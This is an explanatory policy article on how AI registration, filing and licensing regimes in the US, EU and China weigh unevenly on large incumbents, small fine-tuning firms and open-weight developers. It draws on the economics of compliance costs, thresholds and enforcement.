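# Uneven enforcement of AI registration and licensing regimes between large and small developers

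## What are AI registration and licensing, and in what ways can they fall unevenly?

Governments can oversee the companies and laboratories that build AI models through registration or licensing. Registration requires a developer to give an authority information about itself or its model, but does not let the authority block the model's release. Licensing requires a developer to get the authority's permission before releasing a model or, in some proposals, before training it. Since 2023, China, the European Union and several US states have adopted arrangements that fall between the two.

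Observers disagree about which developers these rules burden. Some say the rules bind only a few large incumbents, meaning established companies with high revenue and models that are among the most capable, and don't reach anyone else, including developers who offer capable models for free download. Others say small developers struggle with the paperwork, while incumbents absorb the cost and gain protection from competitors.

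Both complaints appear in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), an essay by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. The former chairman came to think that these licences had enriched the companies lucky enough to hold them. The essay also warns of "pirate AI". The commission once shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a common laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and the former chairman expected free models to make unlicensed AI about as easy to set up.

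### From a register to a licence

A register is the weakest of these instruments. The 2023 draft of the EU AI Act required developers to enter systems for eight sensitive areas, including biometric identification and law enforcement, in an EU database (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*). A duty to notify is narrower because only developers above some threshold have to report. The US executive order of October 2023 imposed this duty on developers of the largest models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters.

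Publishing a safety framework takes more work. The framework describes how a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. California, New York and Illinois have built their laws around these frameworks, transparency duties and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. China's filing procedure goes further. The provider of a public generative AI service submits a safety assessment and, in practice, waits for the authorities to accept the filing before launching.

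Licensing is at the strong end of these regimes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another bill would require permission earlier, before training. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose head would decide what counts as "advanced" and could change the definition as the technology develops. Supporters of training licences argue that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that a developer may use a powerful model for years without releasing it widely.

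Neither bill is law. Most of the AI laws now in force require developers to provide information or publish a plan, but leave the decision to release with the developer instead of requiring a licence. The main exception is China's filing requirement, which works like a licence in practice, though it isn't called one.

A scheme's name does not reliably show whether it is registration or licensing. Guha and colleagues point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing their costs and benefits and approving them, which makes the registration a licence. They distinguish the two by how much review the authority carries out before the activity may begin.

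President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to the most capable AI models and expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, which made them unavailable to the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this step turned the voluntary scheme into a licensing system in practice. A commentary at Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a licence without statutory authority. The two positions are compatible, because an unlawful licensing requirement can still operate if companies comply and no court is asked to rule on it.

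### Compute, thresholds, fine-tuning and open weights

Nearly all of these rules need a way to pick out the models that matter, and the commonest is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out while training the model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on a pair of numbers with decimal places. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. So a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text takes about

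6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

Training a model with ten times the parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. The largest training runs probably passed that mark in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

A threshold is the level at which duties begin. Compute is a convenient threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas researchers have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Lawmakers can also set thresholds by revenue, number of users, or what a model can do. Guha and colleagues mention a proposal that would have required registration for any model able to score 1300 on the SAT, the US college entrance test. The executive order of June 2026 also uses capability. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme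 covers, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to fit it to a task or change how it behaves. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 operations, only a ten-thousandth of the original run. This creates a problem for rules based on capability thresholds, since a regulator may judge a model to be below the threshold and later find that fine-tuning, clever prompting or a link to other software has raised it above.

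An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access through a website or a software connection. "Open-weight" does not mean the same as "open-source", though the boundary is unsettled. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that many popular models come with their makers' own licence terms, which fall short of the usual open-source standard. These licences are contracts about copying and use, not government licences. For a regulator, the important property of open-weight models is that their release is irreversible. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, observes that nobody can contain such a model after release and that others can fine-tune it to get past its safeguards. An authority can take a private-weight model off the market by withdrawing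 the company's permission, but doing the same to an open-weight developer does not remove the copies already downloaded.

### Coverage, enforcement and burden

"Uneven" can mean at least three things in this debate, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from running them together.

The law itself sets coverage, meaning which developers and models the duties apply to. Coverage can be uneven on purpose. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required a licence only from "dominant" platforms, defined as those above certain thresholds for monthly users and annual sales. A small rival offering the same kind of service would not have needed a licence.

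Enforcement concerns which of the covered developers the authority questions, inspects or punishes. It can fall far short of coverage, as it has in medicine. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, with penalties for lateness that can reach thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study of a sample of trials in which almost 55% broke the reporting rules, while officials shied away from punishing anyone. Enforcement of an AI model register could also fall short because there are so many models. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already held over 120,000 of them in October 2023. An authority that cannot read every entry has to choose which to read, and it may choose unevenly even if the law treats all developers alike.

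Burden is the demand that compliance places on a developer relative to its size, including fees, staff time, delay, and the effort of finding out what the rule requires. The voluntary US scheme shows how that effort can differ between firms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework in August 2026 without publishing it and previewed it to a selected group of technology companies, while smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from those talks. Some of the absent developers may never build a model that the scheme covers, but they cannot check because the public still doesn't know which models it covers, one of the unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

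The rival answers mostly concern different senses of unevenness. The complaint that rules miss open-weight and small developers is about coverage and enforcement, while the complaint that rules crush small developers is mostly about burden. Both could be true of the same law, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

### Four invented developers

Four imaginary developers make the point easier to see. All the figures are made up.

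| Developer | Yearly revenue | Operations in its own training | Way of release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large incumbent | $20 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Sells access, keeps the weights private |
| Well-funded laboratory | None; holds $3 billion from investors | 2 × 10^26 | Plans to sell access |
| Small fine-tuning firm | $2 million | 10^21, on top of the foreign developer's model | Sells a tool for insurance claims |
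| Open-weight developer abroad | $80 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Free download; no office or assets in the country |

Suppose first that the country requires everyone who offers a model to its public to register, and that preparing the documents costs $500,000. The rule covers all four developers, but the burden is uneven. The incumbent earns $500,000 in about thirteen minutes, while the fine-tuning firm needs three months. The laboratory has no revenue, but the sum is only a six-thousandth of its cash. Enforcement is uneven in a different way. If the foreign developer ignores the rule, the authority can send letters but has nothing to seize, whereas the fine-tuning firm has a local address and a bank account.

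If the country replaced this rule with duties only for developers that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year, only the incumbent would be covered. California and New York use these thresholds to define a "large frontier developer". The burden would be slight, and the authority could inspect the one company thoroughly. But coverage would be very uneven. The laboratory's model took two thirds of the incumbent's compute and may well be just as capable, but it would be exempt because the laboratory has not sold anything yet. Whether that is a defect depends on the law's purpose, since revenue is a fair guide to which developers can afford a compliance department but a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

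A third rule might require a three-month review and approval before the release of any model above 10^26 operations, whoever trained it. Legally, it would apply equally to the incumbent, the laboratory and the foreign developer. The incumbent keeps selling its previous model while it waits. The laboratory has nothing to sell, and if it spends $150 million a month, the review uses up $450 million, or 15% of its money. The foreign developer puts its weights online on the first day and gains customers that the other two cannot yet serve. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment from a geopolitical forecasting company, raised a similar concern that the American restrictions of June 2026 could hand a victory to Chinese rivals.

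Whether the fine-tuning firm needs a licence under the approval rule depends on how the law is drafted. If the law counts only the firm's own training operations, the firm can carry on. If it also counts those used to train the underlying model, the firm, with $2 million in revenue, becomes a frontier developer and needs a licence. The law might also forbid anyone to build on an unapproved model. The firm would then lose its product if the foreign developer refused to apply for approval, even though the threshold is a hundred thousand times the number of operations in the firm's own training.

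## Why would the same rule weigh differently on large and small developers?

The four invented developers had identical duties but very different results, mainly because some compliance costs do not grow with the company. A developer that must publish a safety framework needs a lawyer to read the statute, engineers to run the tests and somebody to write up the results, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If this work costs $2 million, that is 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion and 20% for one with revenue of $10 million. If both normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the large developer loses 0.2% of its profit, while the small one goes from a $1 million profit to a $1 million loss.

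### Fixed costs and the case for exemptions

Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, an economic analysis of small-business exemptions from 2004, writes the simplest version of this cost as

total cost = FC + α × size

where FC is the fixed cost and α is the extra cost for each unit of size. Dividing by size gives the cost per unit, FC/size + α, which falls towards α as the firm grows. For an AI developer, α might cover incident reports, since more users produce more incidents. If FC is $2 million and α is one cent per dollar of revenue, the $10 million developer pays 21 cents of every dollar it earns and the $10 billion developer pays just over one cent.

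Small firms can sometimes reduce the burden of a fixed cost by sharing it. Bradford gives the example of the standard pension plan, which American consultants designed once and sold to many small employers. A consultant could sell template safety frameworks in the same way, though each developer would still have to test its own model.

High costs for small firms do not settle whether the law should exempt them, because regulating them also prevents some harm. Bradford assumes that the harm prevented grows with size too, at a rate β, as it does when a bigger factory emits more smoke. An exemption then raises welfare for every firm whose compliance costs exceed the harm prevented:

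FC + α × size > β × size, or size < FC / (β − α)

If the rule prevents five cents of harm per dollar of revenue, the cut-off is $2 million / (0.05 − 0.01), or $50 million in revenue. Regulating the $10 million developer would cost $2.1 million and prevent $500,000 of harm, while regulating the $10 billion developer would cost $102 million and prevent $500 million.

Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, reached a compatible conclusion using a model in which the regulator taxes harmful activity and collecting the tax is costly. When large firms have lower compliance costs per unit, lighter rules for small firms can sometimes leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

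For AI, a lot depends on how size is measured. Bradford recommends measuring it by whatever the harm varies with, or by a proxy that tracks the harm closely. He also considers the legal scholar Richard Pierce's objection that small businesses cause more than their share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford replies that some exemption is still efficient, because a small enough firm does almost no harm but would pay the full fixed cost.

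That reply works for factories but not for every AI developer. The invented laboratory had no revenue, but its model may have been as capable as the incumbent's, so the theory supports exempting the small fine-tuning firm much better than exempting the laboratory.

Exemptions also create work for officials, who have to check which firms qualify, and for firms, which have to find out whether they do. Some firms spend money to qualify. Brock and Evans, quoted by Bradford, add that tiering "preserves inefficient small businesses whose operation decreases social welfare".

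Bradford gives an example in which exempting small firms from a rule is a mistake because they could merge. Five firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule that prevents 90 of harm at each firm, so applying the rule costs more than it saves if they stay separate. If they could merge for 50 and the merged company could comply for 350, applying the rule would cost 400 and prevent 450 of harm. Bradford counts any loss of competition as part of the cost of merging. In AI, where only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, that loss could easily be the largest cost.

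### The step at a threshold

An exemption needs a cut-off, and the cut-off creates a sudden step in costs. Suppose that duties begin once revenue passes $500 million, that they cost $5 million a year, and that a developer keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before paying for them. At $500 million it is exempt and keeps $50 million. At $510 million it makes $51 million, pays $5 million for compliance and keeps $46 million. Its profit does not get back to $50 million until revenue reaches $550 million. The general formula is

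extra revenue needed = yearly cost of the duties / profit margin

which here is $5 million / 0.10 = $50 million. With a margin of 25% the gap shrinks to $20 million, and with a margin of 2% it widens to $250 million.

A developer that would have earned $530 million does better to stop at $500 million, since at $530 million it would keep only $48 million after compliance. It can turn down a contract or delay a product until the next financial year. If enough firms do this, many will end up just below the threshold and few just above it.

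A developer can also avoid the rule by splitting into two companies. If each has $265 million in revenue, both are exempt, and the split saves money as long as running them separately adds less than $5 million a year in costs. Lawmakers can block this by counting the revenue of the whole corporate group, as California and New York do.

*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) shows that gathering below a threshold can also do good, though economists usually treat it as a waste because productive firms hold themselves back. In Kaplow's model, firms differ in productivity, and the regulator can see their output but not their productivity. The most productive firms stay above the threshold and comply. Firms in the middle cut their output to exactly the threshold, and the least productive were already below it.

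In this model, regulation reduces but does not eliminate the harm from each unit of output. Suppose each unit causes harm of 10 without regulation and 6 with it. A firm that goes from 100 regulated units to 50 unregulated ones reduces total harm from 600 to 500. If it cuts output only to 80 units, harm rises to 800. When a firm would earn the same profit by staying regulated as by shrinking to avoid regulation, the change in harm is the whole effect on welfare.

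Kaplow concludes, contrary to the simple fixed-cost argument, that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption, and that in some cases it is best to have no exemption. Who gains from a threshold is also partly an empirical question. Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen estimated that small firms gained the most from French labour laws that begin at 50 employees, and that workers lost the most.

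Kaplow's argument that gathering just below a threshold can reduce harm applies only partly to AI. A factory that makes less pollutes less, but a developer that turns away customers still has the same model, and anyone who steals it gets the same capabilities. Fast-growing companies also have little incentive to gather below a revenue threshold. A developer that doubles its revenue every year goes from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, so it would be foolish to stop growing to save $5 million. Gathering is more likely among slower-growing firms that already make a profit.

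### Why fines deter rich firms and not poor ones

So far every firm has obeyed the rule or legally avoided it. A firm can also ignore it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice under risk. With Y as the income from an offence, f as the punishment in money and p as the probability of punishment, the expected utility of offending is

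p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

In Becker's theory, people offend if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. He meant the theory to cover all violations, including tax evasion and traffic offences. Polinsky and Shavell survey the same questions for inspectors and regulators in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005).

The formula becomes simpler for a firm that cares only about its average financial result. If it skips a duty, it expects Y − p × f. If it complies at a cost of C, it gets Y − C. So it complies when

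p × f > C

A developer facing a $300 million fine for skipping a duty that costs $2 million to meet complies if the chance of punishment is above 2/300, or 0.67%. Punishing one violator in a hundred would therefore be enough to make it comply.

For firms that weigh risk in this neutral way, only the product of p and f matters. Becker observed that the state could then save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them very heavily. But the offender has to be able to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out what happens when it cannot. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000, because losing everything is the worst that can happen in either case. Shavell was writing about liability for accidents, but a fine has the same limit. With A for the firm's assets, the condition becomes

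p × (the smaller of f and A) > C

A firm with $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million by skipping the duty, which would cost $2 million to meet. Skipping is cheaper even if the authority is certain to catch the firm, and raising the fine from $300 million to $3 billion makes no difference.

| Developer's assets | Most it can lose to a $300 million fine | Chance of punishment that makes a $2 million duty worth obeying |
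| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $5 million | $5 million | Over 40% |
| $50 million | $50 million | Over 4% |
| $300 million or more | $300 million | Over 0.67% |

A fine can change a firm's behavior even if the firm could not pay all of it. The developer with $50 million could pay only a sixth of the penalty, yet a 5% chance of punishment would be enough to make it comply. Shavell found something similar for negligence. A careful party owes nothing after an accident, so some parties take proper care even though they could not pay for all the harm they might cause.

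The firm with $1 million also could not pay for the $2 million duty without new investors, so it must choose between launching illegally and not launching. If it expects to make $200,000 from the launch but has a 30% chance of losing its $1 million, an expected loss of $300,000, it is better off staying out. Fines can therefore drive the poorest developers out of the market even though they cannot get those developers to comply.

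Among small developers, the burden falls on those that obey. If one developer with $10 million in revenue and few assets spends $2 million on compliance and a similar one spends nothing, the second can charge much less. Kaplow notes that firms too poor to pay fines, which often also have little reputation to lose, gain an inefficient competitive advantage this way. Economists commonly cite such firms as a reason to regulate in advance instead of relying on fines or lawsuits afterwards, but regulators often exempt them.

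Shavell discusses several remedies. The state can threaten managers with prison, a penalty that doesn't depend on the firm's wealth. It can require safety precautions before a firm may start the activity, which is probably the best theoretical argument for licensing AI developers, provided the authority can stop an unlicensed launch. It can also require insurance or minimum assets. Shavell (2005) later analysed these two requirements for individuals, and many of the conclusions are likely to hold for firms.

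A minimum-asset rule is hard on small firms. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are rare, causes only about $100,000 on average. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out owners with less than that who would gladly pay the $100,000.

### A model in which weak safety rules backfire

A rule aimed at one company can also change what its supplier does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with a regulator, a generalist company that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The companies differ in their place in the supply chain, not in size, though in AI the specialist is often smaller.

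The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both. The companies then bargain over how to divide the revenue. Next, the generalist brings the product to some safety level s, and the specialist sets the final level t, which cannot be lower than s. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the product's only quality and customers pay for it, so that revenue equals t. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue evenly, the payoffs are

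generalist: t/2 − s²

specialist: t/2 − (t − s)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.50 and each company's payoff is 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeded. The generalist can then spend nothing on safety and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist spends 0.2401 and receives 0.2450, so it still just prefers to stay in business. The generalist also receives 0.2450, at no cost. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the specialist's payoff falls from 0.1875 to 0.0049.

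That calculation keeps the split even. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies choose the split that maximizes their joint payoff under the rule. The generalist then does half the safety work but takes about 88% of the revenue, which leaves the specialist with a payoff of zero. Safety is again 0.49.

Safety can fall by much more than 0.01 in this model. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so the loss can approach a quarter of the unregulated level. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist would lose more in revenue than it saved. A minimum of 0.50 or above cannot lower safety, because the specialist must at least match the unregulated level or leave the market.

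Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum of this kind exists for every revenue split that gives both companies a share. The range of minimums that backfire widens as the generalist's share grows, so a specialist with little bargaining power is more exposed to them.

Regulating both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises to 0.25. Promising each other to meet these levels would not have worked, because once the generalist had spent its money, the specialist would have done better to cut its own contribution. The rule binds both companies, which gives them a reason to ask for regulation even when it would not shut out rivals.

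The proof covers costs that rise with the square of safety, and Laufer and colleagues expect it to extend to steeper cost curves. They also solved 49,686 games by computer in which the product had a performance level as well as a safety level, and again found that a weak minimum can reduce safety when it falls mostly on the specialist. One assumption that matters more for AI policy is that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, neither company in the simple version would invest in it, so no rule could push safety lower.

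The other assumption is that the specialist always meets the minimum or leaves the market. A specialist with few assets might do neither, for the reasons Shavell gives. If the generalist expected the specialist to ignore the rule, it could no longer pass on the work, and both companies would go back to adding 0.25 each. So the rule backfires only if officials enforce it well against specialists, including small ones, and set the standard slightly below what the industry already does. The theorem shows a risk of laws that regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models, so it does not apply to the California and New York duties on frontier models, which fall on the generalist.

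## Who files, who waits and who is punished under China's filing system?

China places duties both on the company that builds a model and on the company that adapts it for the public, the two positions in the supply chain that Laufer and colleagues modelled. Its main rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, applies them with its local offices. The rules set no compute or revenue threshold, so a two-person company with a public chatbot faces the same procedure as Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology groups.

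### How a service gets its number

*企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a guide by two lawyers at the Chinese firm JT&N, explains that the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, pictures, audio or video to the public inside China. The guide is for companies that had put AI into a product and assumed that somebody else had done the paperwork. The Measures don't cover research or any use that doesn't reach the Chinese public. A company that gives its own staff a question-answering tool on a closed network doesn't normally have to file, though data protection law still applies.

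A service offered to the public must go through the filing procedure if it has "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). This means that the service could shape what people think or help them act together. Chatbots can meet this condition because they will talk about almost anything, and Qian's *China's AI Landscape* describes the duty as covering every public-facing model.

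Older rules add a separate algorithm filing. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces it to two regulations. The first, in force since March 2022, covers the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds, short-video apps and search results. Providers whose algorithms can influence opinion must file them and carry out a safety assessment. The second took effect in January 2023 and covers "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, voices, music, images or virtual people. It extends the algorithm filing to "technical supporters", which supply the technology for another company's service.

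The generative AI filing requires a much fuller account from the company. According to 朱 and 吕, the company generally has to explain where the model came from, what data trained it, what the service can do, how the company controls the content and what it has done about safety risks. The company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national regulator completes the filing. Beijing's office takes questions and applications by telephone for four and a half hours each working day, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

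Applications that directly call a model which has already completed this process go through a lighter procedure, local registration, which the local office handles without a separate national filing. The office mainly asks who runs the application, which filed model it calls, what it offers and how the operator will keep it safe. Operators of both kinds of service must then prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so that a user or an app store can check it.

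The boundary between the two procedures matters a great deal to small firms. Suppose the invented insurance-claims firm from the earlier example wanted to offer its tool to the Chinese public. If it used a filed model through an API and added its own instructions and insurance documents, it would normally need only local registration. If it fine-tuned an open-weight model and ran it on its own servers, it might need the full national filing, even though fine-tuning took a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model.

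朱 and 吕 report that no published rule specifies how much fine-tuning moves a company from one procedure to the other. They suggest looking at whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do substantially different things, whether the company controls it independently and who answers for its output. A large incumbent can have its lawyers argue this with the local office, while a small firm might decide not to fine-tune.

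The lighter procedure therefore helps small firms, but it also gives them a reason to rent a model from a developer that has already filed. Such developers gain customers who might otherwise have adapted an open-weight model themselves. The size of this effect depends on how officials treat a copy of a filed model that someone else runs unmodified. The regulator's notices allow local registration for applications that call a filed model through a software connection "or other means", and Qian counts both these applications and unmodified, locally installed open models as deployments. That suggests that an unmodified copy can often take the lighter route, but only if the original model has been filed.

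### How fast the lists have grown

The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes running totals of filed services and registered applications. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services and 435 locally registered applications at the end of 2025. That year added 446 services and 330 applications, so the totals a year earlier must have been 302 and 105. For 2026, Digital Policy Alert covers January and February, and TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reproduces the notice for May and June. The latest totals are in the regulator's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on November 20.

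| Period | New national filings | New local registrations | Total filed | Total registered locally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registrations grew much faster than filings in the second half of the period. Officials registered almost five times as many applications in September and October as in January and February. Some of this increase must reflect the spread of AI into ordinary apps. But the regulator also began a campaign in April 2026 against companies that had failed to file or register. Qian puts the usual review of a deployed model at two to three months, so companies that the campaign frightened into applying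 between May and August would have appeared in the totals from July onwards, which is when the numbers jumped. The timing alone can't separate the campaign's effect from the growth in apps.

These lists are much smaller than the full collection of algorithm records, and commentators sometimes confuse the two. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a study by the policy consultancy Trivium China, combined them and found 3,739 entries in April 2025, of which 3,234 were deep synthesis algorithms and 505 were generative AI services. The 505 probably includes local registrations, because it looks too high for national filings alone. China Daily reported 538 filed services at the end of August 2025, 192 more than in March, which puts the March figure at 346.

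The algorithm records still show who files. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66 entries, the most of any group, because they run many apps and subsidiaries. One entry is for a tool that writes minutes of video calls, and another is for one that answers questions from restaurants on a food delivery platform. DeepSeek, the start-up whose model R1 surprised foreign observers in January 2025, had three entries, so a company's number of entries is a poor guide to how capable its models are.

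Trivium lists 341 entries from twenty well-known Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, or about 9% of the total. State bodies and established companies in other industries account for part of the rest, but Trivium estimates that around 2,000 companies were offering generative AI to the public, most of which an investor would not recognise. It found 971 entries that filers described as "large models" and suspected that most were lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. So the Chinese system reaches small developers, including fine-tuning firms that a compute threshold would usually leave out.

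### Who waited, and who was paid to file

Qian examined more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and puts the usual time from application to listing at two to five months, though this varies a lot between cases. Simple deployments tend to take two to three months. Developers have to finish a model before submitting it, so they wait after they have spent most of the money and have a product ready to sell.

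New deployments in the records surged about three months after DeepSeek released R1, and newly developed models surged about six months after the release. Qian links the first surge to companies rushing to put DeepSeek's model into their products, and the second to rivals rushing to catch up. The review delayed both groups' legal release to the public but did not stop either.

These delays cover only successful applications, because the regulator lists completed filings but does not publish refusals, withdrawals or applications still waiting after a year. If small firms give up more often than large ones, the average delay for successful applications will make the system look easier for small firms than it is.

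The order in which developers entered the algorithm records gives some idea of who was ready first. Alibaba began launching generative services in 2022, the earliest of the major companies. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and MiniMax, two start-ups that later sold shares in Hong Kong, filed almost a year before other start-ups. Most of the remaining frontier developers entered the records in the middle or second half of 2024. Qian reads the early filings by Z.ai and MiniMax as a sign of technical readiness and skill in dealing with regulators. They also show that incumbents were not the only companies to get through early. But the entry date alone can't show whether a late company faced a long wait or had no product to file earlier.

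Established developers have another advantage, because the records list families of models and mostly leave out new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry. The algorithm filing was supposed to track updates, but only a few developers refiled, all in 2022 and 2023. If an update needs no new filing, a developer that is already listed can improve its model repeatedly while a newcomer waits for permission to offer its first one. However, officials may have reviewed some updates without publishing anything.

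Local governments have offset some of the cost by paying companies to file. According to Qian, Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Dozens of cities offer one-off payments of 500,000 to 5 million yuan for a filing. Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens, a very low threshold, since large training runs use trillions.

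A flat reward partly reverses the problem of fixed compliance costs, because 5 million yuan matters far more to a start-up than to Alibaba, but it may not cover the cost of the wait. A start-up that spends 2 million yuan a month, for example, would lose between 4 million and 10 million yuan over a delay of two to five months if it had no other income. A reward of 500,000 yuan would cover about a week of spending, and 5 million would cover two and a half months. The start-up's real loss may be lower, because it can sell to a single business customer or work on another product while it waits.

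The money also affects where companies file. Five places (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for over 80% of the development and deployment in Qian's data. Talent and investors were already there, but richer local governments can also afford larger rewards. Qian warns that some entries may reflect companies shopping for subsidies, so the totals are a poor measure of innovation. They are also a poor measure of burden, because a company may file for the subsidy even if it finds filing expensive.

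Beijing's share seems to be falling slowly. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) put it at 30% of filed models in January. By late October the city had 325 filed services, or about 26% of the national total. Local registration was concentrated too. Shanghai had 211 registered services on August 3, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026), when the whole country had between 600 and 730. A developer in a poorer province gets a smaller reward, and its local office has probably handled far fewer cases.

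Foreign firms held only 0.5% of the entries that Trivium counted in April 2025, or about nineteen. They included the British consumer health company Haleon and the American manufacturer GE, and Qian's later data also includes Tesla. These are large firms from other industries, which suggests that cost alone doesn't explain the small foreign share. Some foreign AI developers don't offer their services in China at all, for reasons that may have nothing to do with filing.

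*人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in July 2026 the regulator announced seven filings for AI that runs on phones, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI. The other five came from Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi and Nubia. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a November report that Apple had also completed the filing for tablets and laptops. Foreign companies can therefore complete the filing, but Apple and Samsung are among the largest companies in the world, so their success is weak evidence about a foreign start-up's chances.

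### Open weights and other activity outside the system

The Chinese authorities set up the filing system to watch over public discussion and social stability inside the country, which explains its gaps. Qian lists these as AI that companies use internally, research that doesn't reach the public (including military research) and services that Chinese companies run overseas. Tools made for a single business customer don't appear in the filings either. A company could therefore train a model with dangerous abilities, use it for a year on its own work and never file, as long as it offered nothing to the Chinese public. Supporters of training licences in the United States worry about this situation.

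Open-weight release falls partly into the same gap. Article 2 of the Measures covers services that provide generated content to the public inside China, and excludes development that involves no such service. On the most natural reading, a developer that only uploads its weights is not providing generated content to anyone. The filing duty falls instead on the company that uses those weights to build a public chatbot.

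The older deep synthesis rules make this less certain. They require technical supporters to file their algorithms if the technology can influence opinion, and an official could argue that a developer who gives away weights is supporting every service built on them. Even then, the developer would need only an algorithm filing, not the fuller generative AI filing. Many Chinese open-weight developers also run public chatbots and have to file for those anyway, so the question comes up less often.

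In July 2026, for example, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model at the time, according to Merits & Tree. Qian found that all earlier Kimi models shared one entry in the records. If officials kept to that practice, K3 added nothing to the public list, even though it was far larger than its predecessors and anyone could download it.

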